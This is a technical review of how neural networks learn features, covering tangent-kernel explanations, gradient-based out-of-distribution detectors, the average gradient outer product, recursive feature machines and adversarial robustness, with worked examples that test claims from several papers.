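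The chapter also suggests a matrix closer to the original question. Its rows are the ordinary input gradients at the training examples, which can be computed without following the training path. Comparing this matrix before and after training would show how much of the network's sensitivity comes from the initial weights. In the cases Bell plots, the number of components needed for 95% of the variation decreases during training.

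These rows differ from the path formula Bell equates them with, in which x_j moves both as a test input and as a training example. In the one-step linear model, the input gradient at the training image x_1 is x_1 if only the test input moves. If the image moves in both roles, the output is ‖x_1‖² and its gradient is 2x_1.

Bell also compares two networks with different initial weights, finds that their matrices G(x) share many components at two test images, and connects this to adversarial perturbations that work on both networks. Shared components would mean that similar changes to the training images affect both predictions. But an adversarial perturbation changes the test image, so the relevant comparison is between input gradients, which Tsilivis and Kempe made directly. Bell's concluding chapter differentiates the path sum with respect to the test input and proposes this as a way to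 study adversarial examples in future work.

### What the spanning theorem covers

In the chapter's other main result, Bell collects the parameter gradients of all training examples at every step and states as a theorem that they span the test gradients that lead to a learned change. The useful part follows directly from the path sum, where each term contains a dot product between g_s(x) and a training gradient from the same step. If g_s(x) is orthogonal to all the training gradients at every step, the learned change is zero and the network's output at x stays at its initial value.

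Bell's proof makes the weaker assumption that the test gradient lies outside the span, and concludes that the dot products are zero. This does not follow, because the vector (1, 1) lies outside the span of (1, 0) but their dot product is 1. A correct version splits g_s(x) into a part within the span of that step's training gradients and a part orthogonal to that span. Only the first part contributes to the learned change.

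The condition has to hold throughout training. In the worked example v(w · x), the parameter gradient at (0, 1) was initially orthogonal to the one at the training image, but training still raised the output at (0, 1) by 0.272. The result also depends on the optimiser, because Adam and weight decay can both move the weights outside the span of the training gradients.

Exact orthogonality is unlikely in ordinary networks. For example, if the output includes an adjustable constant, that constant contributes 1 to the kernel, so the contributions from all the other weights would have to add up to exactly −1 for every training example.

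The theorem also does not identify input directions that the network ignores. In the linear model trained on (1, 0), the parameter gradient is the input itself, so the gradient at the test input (0, 1) is orthogonal to the training gradient at every step, and the output there stays at zero. But the model learns a response of 1 to the first pixel at every input, including (0, 1), where the kernel is zero but has a nonzero slope.

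### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Bell mainly applies the theorem to out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike those the network was trained to handle, such as a photograph of a cat given to a digit classifier. If the parameter gradients of familiar inputs lie within a small subspace, a gradient largely outside it may indicate an unfamiliar input. The learned change for such an input need not be small, because its gradient could have a component of ordinary size within the subspace and an even larger one outside it.

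Bell tested this by building a reduced basis from the training gradients at the final weights and projecting the gradients of MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing images onto it. He presents histograms of the projected lengths as a proof of concept and does not compare the method with other detectors on standard benchmarks. The two data sets differ in many obvious ways, so separating them is weak evidence for the method.

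Bell also argues that the theorem explains why earlier gradient-based detectors work. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced one of these, GradNorm. It measures how far the predicted probabilities are from uniform, takes the gradient of this measure with respect to the weights, and uses the gradient's length as the score. Familiar inputs tend to have longer gradients. On ImageNet, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, GradNorm wrongly accepted 54.7% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 71.0% for the best earlier method tested. Using the gradients of all weights instead of only the last layer's raised this rate to 69.4%.

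This score depends on the gradient's length but not its direction, so it does not measure whether the gradient lies within the span of the training gradients. Huang and colleagues show that the last layer's score can be computed without calculating a gradient, by multiplying the summed size of the activations entering that layer by the summed distance of the predicted probabilities from 1/C, where C is the number of classes.

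In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) tested whether gradients help detect unfamiliar inputs. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across six pairings of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), the best gradient score averaged 0.926, while two scores computed only from the predicted probabilities averaged 0.933 and 0.935. These differences are small compared with the variation between pairings, but they give no sign that gradients are necessary. Bell suggests that the spanning theorem resolves this puzzle, but a theorem about gradient directions cannot explain why scores without gradients do equally well.

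Other detectors are closer to the theorem. *GradOrth* (2023) projects a test input's gradient onto a low-dimensional subspace computed from familiar data, and treats a large projection as a sign that the input is familiar. It uses only the last layer's gradient, which is the output error times the incoming activations, so it can compute the subspace from activations alone.

*Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of a gradient such a subspace captures. For held-out images from a ten-class data set, the part left out after projecting onto the top 10 principal components of the training gradients had 62% of the gradient's length. With 200 components, this fell to 8%. The gradients of familiar inputs are therefore concentrated in relatively few directions, as the detection idea assumes, but ten directions are too few to capture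 most of their length.

Wu and colleagues then gave the projected gradients to six existing scoring methods. On ImageNet, an ensemble combining gradients with ordinary activations wrongly accepted 19.6% of unfamiliar images, about 11 percentage points less than the best earlier method. One of the six methods, based on distance to class averages, did no better than chance with the projected gradients. The success of these scores does not directly test the detection idea, because they use a gradient's position inside the subspace and the idea concerns the part outside it.

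### A guarantee in one direction

*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem that justifies looking outside the subspace more directly. The theorem uses the matrix obtained by averaging the parameter gradient times its own transpose over the distribution of familiar inputs. If the gradient is continuous at x and has a component outside the range of this matrix, then x lies outside the support of the distribution. This follows because familiar inputs almost always have gradients within the range. If x were in the support, there would be familiar inputs arbitrarily close to it, and continuity would force its gradient into the range as well.

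The converse of this guarantee does not hold, because an unfamiliar input can also have a gradient inside the range. If the gradients of familiar inputs span the whole space, the method cannot detect any unfamiliar input, which is the same difficulty that full rank causes for G(x). The theorem also does not imply that the network's answer at x is wrong, or that the learned change there is small.

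In practice one has to estimate the matrix from data. Suppose its true rank is C, its smallest non-zero eigenvalue is λ_C and the estimate is off by at most ε. Seleznova and colleagues prove that x is still certain to be unfamiliar if the estimated subspace contains less than

1 − 2ε/(λ_C − ε)

of the gradient's squared length. With ε at a tenth of λ_C, this threshold is 0.78. It drops to zero once ε reaches a third of λ_C, and after that the result can no longer certify any input.

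Their detector, GradPCA, estimates the subspace from the average gradient of each class, because examples from the same class tend to have similar gradients in a well-trained classifier. By default it uses only the weights of the last hidden layer. If an input's gradient in that layer were orthogonal to the training gradients, that layer would make no learned contribution to the output, but the other layers could still change it.

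Seleznova and colleagues compared GradPCA with many other detectors on public models. The table gives the average AUROC, in per cent, for five of them. "Pretrained" networks were trained first on a larger collection of images and then on the named data set.

| Detector | CIFAR-100, pretrained | ImageNet, pretrained | ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradPCA | 94.0 | 82.1 | 90.2 |
| *GradOrth* | 92.9 | 66.1 | 90.3 |
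| Projected gradients of Wu and colleagues | 87.9 | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| Kernel PCA on activations | 95.4 | 78.8 | 78.7 |
| Highest predicted probability | 82.1 | 61.7 | 71.5 |

GradPCA was the most consistent of these, but on CIFAR-100 a method that looks for a similar subspace in the activations did better without using gradients. *GradOrth* came close to the best result on one ImageNet network and was among the weaker methods on the other, although the two networks have similar architectures and accuracy. Gradient subspaces can therefore be useful for detection, but the best detector depends on the network, and a spanning argument alone does not predict it.

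## When the tangent kernel changes during training

The closed-form explanation uses the kernel's slopes before training, but it still holds if all kernel values later grow by the same factor. The outputs then follow the same path as those of the linearised network, only faster, and both networks have the same input gradient once training converges. The explanation fails when some kernel values change relative to others.

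A common measure of relative change treats two kernel matrices as long lists of numbers and subtracts the cosine of the angle between them from 1:

d(K, K′) = 1 − Σ_ij K_ij K′_ij / (‖K‖_F ‖K′‖_F)

In the worked example v(w · x), the kernel is xᵀ(wwᵀ + v²I)x′. The matrix in brackets starts with 1 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros off it. After gradient flow on the image (1, 0), it has 2.24 and 2.62 on the diagonal and 0.79 off it. On the four images (±1, ±1), the distance between the initial and final kernels is only 0.08, while the kernel's norm grows by 62%. Yet the amplification of the response to the unused pixel comes entirely from the new off-diagonal entry, and the initial kernel does not capture it. Because the distance summarises the change over all pairs of inputs, a small value does not guarantee that the initial kernel explains a particular response.

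### Measurements in standard and adversarial training

Tsilivis and Kempe used this distance to follow the kernel of a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They trained the network once in the standard way and once adversarially, with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, and repeated the experiment on MNIST. In both cases, the kernel rotated quickly at first and then slowed. In adversarial training it moved further but stopped rotating and growing after a few passes through the data. In standard training its norm kept growing and ended orders of magnitude larger. They show the distances as heat maps, so these comparisons are qualitative.

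They also tracked how much of the kernel's squared norm came from its 20 largest eigenvalues. This share was significantly larger in adversarial training, and they infer that the kernel comes to depend more on robust features. However, they had found that robust features correspond to the largest eigenvalues only for fixed kernels of standard models. In addition, the size of an eigenvalue of a fixed kernel affects only the speed of learning.

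Adversarial training complicates the measurement because the training images change along with the weights. Tsilivis and Kempe computed the kernel on the current batch, so some of the change they measured may come from the images. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) separates the two effects by computing one kernel on clean images and another on adversarial ones. Because earlier studies had concentrated on the early stage of training, it computes both kernels after every epoch of 200-epoch runs, for standard training and three adversarial methods.

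Freezing the kernel partway through training tests more directly whether its later changes matter. In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) found that adversarial training quickly leads to a different kernel from standard training. A classifier built on this kernel was robust even when the rest of its training used no adversarial examples. They also trained adversarially on top of a fixed kernel and reached 76.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 4/255. A classifier with a fixed kernel can therefore be considerably robust, although Tsilivis and Kempe could not achieve this by selecting robust features from a standard kernel.

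If the kernel settles early, one can linearise the network around later weights instead of the initial ones. In the worked example, the input gradient is (0.5, 1.099) when the error has halved. Linearising at that point predicts that the rest of training will add (0.5, 0.161), for a total of (1, 1.260). The predicted response to the unused pixel is then off by 0.012, compared with 0.272 when linearising around the initial weights. But this prediction takes as its starting point a response to the unused pixel that has already grown by 0.099, and explaining that growth still requires the path sum.

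These studies date from 2022 and 2023. Tsilivis and Kempe used small images, as did Loo and colleagues. Plenk and colleagues also used handwritten digits for their 2026 measurements. None of this work shows how far the kernel moves in a current language model.

### Where the first step points the weights

The kernel changes systematically because the first layer's weights turn towards particular input directions. A gradient step changes the incoming weights w_i of hidden unit i by −η Σ_j r_j b_i(x_j) x_j, where b_i(x) is again the derivative of the output with respect to w_i · x. This update is a weighted sum of training inputs, and we can work out its coefficients for the first step.

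Take the network f(x) = Σ_i a_i tanh(w_i · x) with many hidden units and very small initial w_i. Its initial outputs are close to zero, so under the squared loss r_j ≈ −y_j. The slope of tanh near zero is about 1, so b_i(x_j) ≈ a_i. The first step is therefore

w_i′ − w_i ≈ η a_i s, with s = Σ_j y_j x_j

All hidden units move along the same input direction s, some forwards and some backwards. For the four images (±1, ±1) with target p + 2q, s is (4, 8), which is parallel to the target's gradient, (1, 2).

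To see what this does to the kernel, let W be the matrix whose rows are the w_i. As long as the hidden units stay near the linear part of tanh, the kernel is

K(x, x′) ≈ xᵀ(WᵀW + ‖a‖²I)x′

If ‖a‖ = 1 and η = 0.1, the first step raises the kernel's factor along (1, 2) from 1 to 1.8 and leaves it at 1 in the perpendicular direction. In the next step, the network learns a response 1.8 times as fast along (1, 2) as in the perpendicular direction. In the linearised network, the two speeds would stay equal.

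The direction s depends on how strongly each pixel covaries with the target, so it can differ from the direction of the target's gradient. If p takes the values ±2 instead of ±1, s becomes (16, 8), and the weights turn mostly towards the first pixel even though the target depends twice as strongly on the second.

For some targets s is zero. One is y = pq, which is 1 when both pixels have the same sign and −1 otherwise. This target causes almost no change in the weights of hidden units near the linear part of tanh. It does change the weights of ReLU units, because each one adds up only the images on which it is active. A unit whose weights are a small multiple of (1, 0.5) is active on (1, 1) and (1, −1). If its output weight is positive, its update points along (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which turns it towards the diagonal (1, 1). Once it has crossed the diagonal, it is active on (1, 1) and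 (−1, 1) instead, and its update points along (2, 0). It therefore keeps returning to the diagonal and grows along it. A unit with a negative output weight turns towards (1, −1) in the same way. The target can be written using these two directions, since (|p + q| − |p − q|)/2 equals pq on all four images.

This calculation holds only while the errors are close to their initial values. It can explain which way the weights first turn, but describing the trained network requires a quantity we can measure at the end of training.

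### The average gradient outer product

To summarise the directions that a network responds to across a data set, we can average the outer product of its input gradient with itself:

A = (1/n) Σ_i ∇_x f(x_i) ∇_x f(x_i)ᵀ

This matrix is the average gradient outer product. For a unit vector u, uᵀAu is the average squared response to u, so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction with the largest average squared response. Squaring prevents responses of opposite sign from cancelling. If the response to a pixel is 3 on half of the images and −3 on the other half, the average gradient for that pixel is zero, but the corresponding diagonal entry of A is 9.

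In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) compare A with WᵀW, the Gram matrix of the first layer's weights. For a direction u, uᵀWᵀWu is the squared length of Wu, so it measures how strongly the first layer passes on a change along u. Their neural feature ansatz is the hypothesis that training makes A and WᵀW proportional. They propose the same for every later layer, with the gradient taken with respect to that layer's input. Later papers allow WᵀW to be proportional to a power of A.

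The worked example satisfies the version with the square root exactly. At the end of training, w is (0.786, 1) and the input gradient is (1, 1.272). Both wwᵀ and the square root of A have 0.618 and 1 on the diagonal and 0.786 elsewhere. Their top eigenvector points more towards the second pixel, although training only amplified a response that was already there. The average gradient outer product includes the initial response, so its top directions are not necessarily ones the network learned from data.

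In their main experiments, Radhakrishnan and colleagues reduced this effect by initialising the first layer's weights close to zero. They trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on 121 tabular classification tasks, and subtracted each layer's initial weights before computing its Gram matrix. The median correlation between the entries of the two matrices was above 0.85. For four tasks on photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the first layer's correlation was between 0.970 and 0.998. Agreement was better in narrower networks and with smaller initial weights, where the kernel changes more. If we subtract the initial weights in the worked example, where they are not small, the cosine similarity with A falls to 0.38.

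They also tested whether A identifies the parts of an image that a network relies on. In a network that detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, the diagonal of A was largest around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with those of one person lowered accuracy by 3.66 percentage points, but replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance. This intervention is stronger evidence than the correlation because it changes the input and measures the effect on the decision.

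The direction a network learns can correspond to an artificial feature of the images. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network on 500 images of planes and 53 of trucks, with a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the class. Training accuracy came close to 100% while test accuracy was still about 80%. With further training, the star's pixels gained weight in both matrices, and test accuracy rose to 99.38% because the network learned to use the star.

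### What a high correlation establishes

The two matrices have a good deal in common even without training. By the chain rule, the input gradient is Wᵀb(x), where b(x) lists the derivatives b_i(x), so

A = WᵀBW

where B is the average of b(x)b(x)ᵀ. If B were a multiple of the identity matrix, A and WᵀW would be proportional for any weights at all. With a single hidden unit, B is just a number, so A and WᵀW are always proportional and the agreement in the worked example reveals nothing about training. In larger networks, the agreement depends on how the weights line up with B. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, cite work that traces it to the alignment of the weights with a related kernel, which compares two inputs through the dot product of their b(x).

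Beaglehole and colleagues also show that this structure helps deep classifiers with small initial weights map examples of the same class to nearly the same internal representation by the end of training. Most of this convergence happened when a layer applied the part of its weights that WᵀW determines, so this structure suppresses directions along which members of a class differ.

For linear networks, one can derive the power of A exactly. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, study L linear layers under gradient flow. They assume that neighbouring layers start out balanced, meaning that W_l W_lᵀ = W_{l+1}ᵀ W_{l+1}, and gradient flow preserves this condition. For two layers, it gives

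A = W₁ᵀ W₂ᵀ W₂ W₁ = W₁ᵀ W₁ W₁ᵀ W₁ = (W₁ᵀ W₁)²

Repeating the substitution for L layers gives W₁ᵀW₁ = A^(1/L). The relative differences between directions are therefore smaller in W₁ᵀW₁ than in A, and they shrink as the network gets deeper. If the average squared response is 100 times larger along one eigenvector of A than along another, the ratio in W₁ᵀW₁ is 10 with two layers but only about 2.5 with five.

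Balanced starting weights are unusual in practice, but weight decay makes neighbouring layers balanced over time. Tansley and colleagues prove that this imbalance shrinks exponentially under weight decay, and their experiments confirm the exponent 1/L for several optimisers when weight decay is strong enough. In one five-layer experiment, the cosine similarity between W₁ᵀW₁ and A^(1/5) was already 0.915 before training and ended at 1.000. Taking a fifth root brings the eigenvalues closer together, which makes most matrices look more alike. Papers that report such a correlation therefore need to include its value at initialisation.

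Nonlinear networks can violate the ansatz even when they fit their target perfectly. Tansley and colleagues give the example max(0, p) + max(0, q), with inputs spread evenly over the four combinations of signs. A network with two ReLU units can represent this function with W equal to the identity matrix. The average gradient outer product A has ½ on the diagonal and ¼ elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are ¾ and ¼, and no positive power of it is proportional to the identity. Yet the cosine similarity between A and the identity is 0.89, or 0.97 if we take the square root of A first. Their Pearson correlation, the measure in the experiments of Radhakrishnan and colleagues, is exactly 1, because adding a constant to every entry of a matrix does not change the correlation. A perfect correlation would be more informative for a matrix with thousands of different entries, but it still would not establish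 proportionality.

Adding a third hidden unit with incoming weights (1, 1) and output weight zero makes the ansatz hold exactly without changing the function the network computes. Whether the ansatz holds therefore depends on both the function and how the network represents it.

A model can also fit a target well without having the right average gradient outer product. Tansley and colleagues compare the target (1/n)cos(n²p) + q with a model that computes only q. For n = 10, the model's error is at most 0.1, but the target's average squared response to p is about 50, while the model's is zero. The cosine similarity between their average gradient outer products is 0.02.

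A newer proposal avoids the exponent. Tansley and colleagues describe the Features at Convergence Theorem, which Boix-Adsera and colleagues proposed in 2025, as an alternative that follows from first-order optimality conditions. We can derive such a condition for the first layer. With an average loss and a penalty ½λ‖W‖², the gradient for W is zero at the end of training, so λW = −(1/n) Σ_j r_j b(x_j) x_jᵀ. Multiplying both sides by Wᵀ gives

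WᵀW = −(1/λn) Σ_j r_j ∇_x f(x_j) x_jᵀ

This holds for nonlinear networks of any depth, provided training with weight decay has converged. Each term corresponds to one training example, so this is more useful than A for tracing the first layer back to the data. As in the fixed-kernel formula with a penalty on the weights, examples with larger remaining errors contribute more.

### Adding feature learning to a kernel machine

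If networks learn by strengthening the directions to which they already respond, the same procedure should help a model with no hidden layers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues built such a model, the recursive feature machine. It starts with an ordinary kernel, for example

K_M(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)/L)

where M is initially the identity matrix and L is now a constant that sets the kernel's width. Kernel regression fits the training data, the fitted function's average gradient outer product becomes the new M (often after taking its square root), and the process repeats. An eigenvalue of 4 in M has the same effect as doubling every input's component along that eigenvector. The fitted function then changes more steeply along the directions that mattered in the previous round.

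In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) applied the recursive feature machine to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. Each input encodes two numbers as 122 zeros and ones. Networks trained on such tasks often show grokking, the late jump in test accuracy that Eichin and colleagues studied in a transformer. The recursive feature machine did too. It fitted its training data exactly in every round, but for the first eight rounds its test accuracy stayed near zero and its test loss hardly changed. By round 30, test accuracy had reached 100%.

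The matrix M had been changing gradually all along. For addition and subtraction, the block linking the first number to the second became nearly circulant. In a circulant matrix, each row is the previous row shifted by one place, so the entry for a pair of numbers depends only on their difference or, in a mirrored version, on their sum. Multiplication and division produced the same pattern once Mallinar and colleagues reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

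To test whether this pattern was sufficient, they put a random circulant matrix into an ordinary Gaussian kernel, without any rounds of learning. This kernel outperformed the recursive feature machine. Transforming the inputs with a random circulant matrix also helped networks with one hidden layer trained on 17.5% of all pairs. Their test accuracy reached 100% within several hundred epochs, while networks with ordinary inputs had not reached it after 3,000.

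In networks trained on half of the pairs without this transformation, the correlation between WᵀW and the square root of A was between 0.924 and 0.955, and both matrices showed the circulant pattern. Penalising the trace of A, which is the average squared length of the input gradient, produced grokking where training without a penalty failed, much as weight decay does. Together with the results with random matrices, this is good evidence that the circulant pattern matters for these tasks. It is weaker evidence that networks find the pattern by the recursive feature machine's procedure, since different procedures can find the same pattern.

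In the master's thesis *K-Inverse-RFM*, Pasternak (2025) looks for conditions under which neural networks and recursive feature machines behave differently. When 32% of the training labels were wrong, the networks kept a test accuracy above 80%, while recursive feature machines scored 68 percentage points lower. Sampling the training pairs with replacement, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, greatly reduced the recursive feature machines' accuracy but barely affected the networks. The networks also did better in six of seven tests that excluded a whole category of pairs, such as those with an even number.

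Kernel regression can cope with label noise if it gets suitable features, but the average gradient outer product does not find them. Pasternak fitted a kernel machine to the first-layer activations of a network trained with 16% wrong labels. It came close to perfect accuracy at all noise levels, better than the full network. Random circulant features also helped. One likely reason the average gradient outer product fails is that a recursive feature machine fits the wrong labels almost exactly in each round, so its gradients reflect the noise from the beginning, whereas a network can learn the general pattern before it fits the noise.

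Networks also outperformed kernel machines with a more compact encoding of the numbers, although both did poorly on several of these tasks. Here, training a kernel machine on the network's first-layer activations closed only part of the performance gap, so later layers must contribute too.

Pasternak's modified version multiplies the labels by a power of the kernel matrix, usually its inverse, before fitting them. It also averages M over several rounds and adds a penalty to the regression. With noisy labels, it closed an average of 64% of the gap to networks and matched them at noise levels up to about 14%. The original procedure therefore captures a part of feature learning that works well on clean, evenly sampled data, but is not a general substitute for following a network's training.

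### A race between robust and non-robust directions

Feature learning also explains adversarial examples differently from a fixed kernel. Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analyse images made of patches. Each class has a robust direction u that appears strongly in a few patches and a non-robust direction v that appears weakly in many. The network is convolutional with one hidden layer, and the outputs of its hidden units grow with the cube of their input near zero. During training, a filter's weights are approximately Au + Bv plus noise, so A and B determine how strongly the filter responds to u and v.

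In their simulation, u appears in one patch with strength 2 and v in 15 patches with strength 1. Early in training, when the loss derivative is roughly constant, the coefficients grow as

dA/dt = 8cA², dB/dt = 15cB²

where 8 is 2³, 15 is 15 × 1³, and c is a constant. The square means that whichever coefficient is ahead also accelerates faster. If both start at 0.01, A has reached only 0.021 by the time B reaches 1. The linearised network would keep both growth rates at their initial values, and the learned changes in B and A would have a ratio of 15 to 8. In the actual network the ratio is nearly 90 to 1, so a modest initial advantage becomes almost complete dominance.

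Li and Li prove that, under their assumptions, standard training leads to this outcome. The network classifies new images well, but an adversary can make nearly all of its answers wrong by replacing the weak direction of the true class with that of another class. As with the kernel attacks of Tsilivis and Kempe, the adversary doesn't need to know the trained weights.

In adversarial training, the perturbation limits the growth of B. The simulation allows changes of up to 1.2, which is enough to erase the weak direction in every patch but can only reduce the strong direction from 2 to 0.8. Once the attack has reached full strength, A still grows at 0.4³, or about 6%, of its former rate, but B stops growing. For roughly the first 150 of 1,000 epochs, the network mainly learned the non-robust directions and had no robust accuracy. After that, A and robust accuracy both started to rise.

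The result depends on the balance between the signals' strength and their number. If the robust direction had strength 3 instead of 2, its growth factor would be 27, which exceeds 15, so standard training would favour it. Li and Li assume that real images have many more weak signals than strong ones. Their theorems cover one hidden layer and one-step attacks, and they leave deeper networks and stronger attacks to future work.

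They also ran experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. To isolate non-robust features, they constructed images that produce the same internal representation as the original images in a network with standard training. For robust features, they matched the representation in an adversarially trained network instead. New networks with standard training were more accurate on the first set, and adversarially trained ones were more accurate on the second. Part of this result comes from how the sets were constructed, because each contains features that a network with the same kind of training already used.

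The two accounts differ on whether networks learn robust features first. With the fixed kernels of Tsilivis and Kempe, a network under standard training mostly learns robust features first, so stopping early should preserve some robustness. In the model of Li and Li, the non-robust directions dominate from the start, so stopping early should not help. Some of the conflict may come from how each defines a feature, since a kernel eigenfunction depends on the whole image while u and v are fixed directions within a patch. Measuring both kinds of feature throughout training in the same network would show which order it follows.

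## Reading features from the trained network's tangent kernel

Instead of freezing the tangent kernel at its initial value or following it along the whole path, one can compute it once, at the final weights θ_T, and treat it as a summary of what the network learned. We write this kernel as K_T(x, x′) and put it in the closed-form solution for the squared loss, leaving out the initial output:

f(x;θ_T) ≈ Σ_i c_i K_T(x, x_i), with c = K_T⁻¹ y

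The conjecture that this formula approximates a trained network is called the empirical NTK (neural tangent kernel) hypothesis. The theory of the lazy regime derives the formula by assuming that the kernel stays constant during training, so the hypothesis does not follow from it. *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, a blog post about the work discussed below, stresses that the hypothesis is a separate proposal for networks whose kernel has changed. Researchers have confirmed it in some cases, but nobody knows in general when it holds.

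We can test the formula on the network v(w · x) after gradient flow on the image (1, 0) with target 1. The final kernel between x and the training image is 2.236p + 0.786q, and the training image's kernel with itself is 2.236, so the formula gives p + 0.352q. The trained network computes p + 1.272q. The formula is correct when the second pixel, q, is 0, but it misses most of the response to that pixel. If we keep the initial output q and fit only the remaining gap, the predicted response to that pixel becomes 1.352. This implies a learned change of 0.352, while the true change is 0.272. The initial kernel predicts no change, so the final kernel is closer. Its prediction is too large because the formula uses the final kernel's slope along q for all of training, while the actual kernel's slope started at zero.

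### A case where the final kernel is exact

For some networks, a version of the formula holds exactly. Suppose that multiplying all the weights by a positive number s multiplies the output by s^L, as in a ReLU network with L layers and no adjustable constants. Differentiating with respect to s at s = 1 gives

θ · ∇_θ f(x;θ) = L f(x;θ)

Now train with an average loss and a penalty ½λ‖θ‖² until the total gradient is zero, so that λθ_T = −(1/n) Σ_i r_i ∇_θ f(x_i;θ_T). Taking the dot product of both sides with ∇_θ f(x;θ_T) gives

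f(x;θ_T) = −(1/Lλn) Σ_i r_i K_T(x, x_i)

For the squared loss, solving for the errors gives the coefficients c = (K_T + LλnI)⁻¹ y, which approach the formula above as the penalty shrinks, provided K_T stays invertible. The coefficients do not depend on x, so in a smooth network the slopes of the final kernel, weighted by them, give the exact input gradient.

In the example, the training image never uses w₂, so even a very weak penalty eventually shrinks it to zero, while v and w₁ both end up close to 1. The formula and the network then both give p. Without the penalty, the initial response remains and the formula omits it. An explanation from the final kernel alone therefore works best when weight decay has had time to remove the effect of the initial weights, whereas the path sum doesn't depend on this. AdamW rescales each weight's gradient, so the weights satisfy a different condition at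 convergence and the identity is no longer exact.

### Eigenvectors and known features

Lin hypothesises that the final kernel's leading eigenvectors track interpretable features, based on the observation that their eigenvalues are often much larger than the rest. A kernel model that keeps only these eigenvectors should then compute nearly the same function.

This argument also needs the targets to lie mostly along the leading eigenvectors, because at the training points the formula gives each eigenvector u_k the weight u_k · y, whatever its eigenvalue. Lin's experiments use networks outside the lazy regime, and some use cross-entropy instead of the squared loss, so she treats the theory as initial motivation and the hypothesis as an empirical conjecture.

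An eigenvector has one entry per data point. To compare it with a feature, Lin lists how active the feature is on each data point and takes the absolute cosine similarity of the two lists. To compare a group of eigenvectors with a family of features, she makes each set orthonormal and then adds up the squared similarities of all pairs. Networks with several outputs have a kernel value for every pair of outputs, so she either takes one output at a time or arranges all the values in one large matrix. She also computes kernels from the weights of a single layer.

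The simplest test uses a network that has to reproduce 50 input numbers after passing them through a hidden layer of 10 or 40 units. Each input number counts as a feature. The kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply after the fiftieth, and an earlier drop separated the features that the network could reconstruct from those it could not. The loss in this model gives some features more weight than others. Including these weights in full, as the theory suggests, brought out only the most important features. With a weaker weighting, the leading eigenvectors matched the features almost one to one, but someone who did not already know the features would have no obvious reason to choose that weighting.

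In the second test, a network with 512 hidden units learned to add two numbers a and b modulo 29. Earlier work had established that the hidden layer produces waves such as cos(2πka/29) and cos(2πkb/29), and that the output layer combines them into waves in a + b. After training, the kernel had two groups of 56 large eigenvalues. The first group's eigenvectors overlapped with the waves in a by 27.54 out of a possible 28, and the second group's overlapped with the waves in a + b by 26.53. Random directions overlapped by about 1.8. The second group appeared when test accuracy jumped, at around epoch 90, although its eigenvectors had started to align with those waves well before then.

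The first group was already there before training. Lin explains that the first layer's kernel contains the factor x · x′, which is zero unless two inputs share a number. This makes the untrained kernel nearly symmetric under shifts of a or b, and any kernel with that symmetry has waves as eigenvectors. Finding waves is therefore no evidence that the network learned them. The second group is much better evidence, because the symmetry alone does not determine which waves get large eigenvalues. But the individual eigenvectors were mixtures of waves, which Lin separated by sorting for smoothness along a and b. This method relies on knowing what kind of feature to look for.

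A one-layer transformer is a harder test because it solves the same task with only a few frequencies, which differ between random seeds. In the main run it used two frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, so the highest possible overlap was 4. The top five eigenvectors for the attention weights and for both matrices of the feed-forward layer had overlaps of 3.86 to 3.90 with the sums of matching waves in a and b. For the output layer, the overlap with waves in a + b was 3.97. Random directions had an overlap of at most 0.16.

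In four more runs, the overlap exceeded half of the maximum in 22 of 24 such comparisons. The lowest was 38% of the maximum, and overlaps tended to be lower in the runs that had generalised less. The sharp drops in eigenvalues did not appear consistently in these runs, so Lin used the known number of frequencies to decide how many eigenvectors to examine. That number would not be available for a network with unknown features.

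### A language model

Lin's formulas also show that the kernel has to improve on principal component analysis of the activations. The transformer's last layer multiplies a list of activations by a weight matrix, so the derivative of each output with respect to its own weights is that list. For each output, the layer's kernel is the dot product of the activations at two inputs, and its eigenvectors are the principal components of the activations, without subtracting the mean, which can be found without a tangent kernel. For earlier layers, each kernel value also contains a factor that compares how the outputs depend on the layer's result at the two inputs, and any advantage over principal components has to come from that factor.

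The version of the paper listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, makes this comparison. Lin computed leading eigenvectors for Gemma-3-270M, a pretrained language model with 270 million weights, on excerpts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. She compared them with automatically generated grammatical labels. Her baseline was the principal components of the activations, with the same budget. The score was again AUROC, which here measured how well excerpts with the label were ranked above those without it.

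In three more random samples of excerpts, the eigenvectors scored higher than the baseline in 36 of 41 comparisons, by about 0.03 on average. For nouns, they scored between 0.96 and 0.97, against 0.90 to 0.93 for the baseline. For punctuation, the baseline scored higher in two of the three samples. Each score is the best Lin found for that label. Picking the best of many directions raises scores above 0.5 even by chance, so the difference from the baseline is more informative than the score.

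The advantage is consistent but modest, and it may arise because the kernel, which is built from gradients of the output, groups excerpts for which the model makes similar predictions. Such grouping would not by itself reveal the steps that produced those predictions. The excerpts that Lin prints for the noun and verb directions share the part of speech of the next word, which the model has to predict. A second baseline that groups excerpts by their predicted probabilities would help settle this. No independent group appears to have published a follow-up on a language model.

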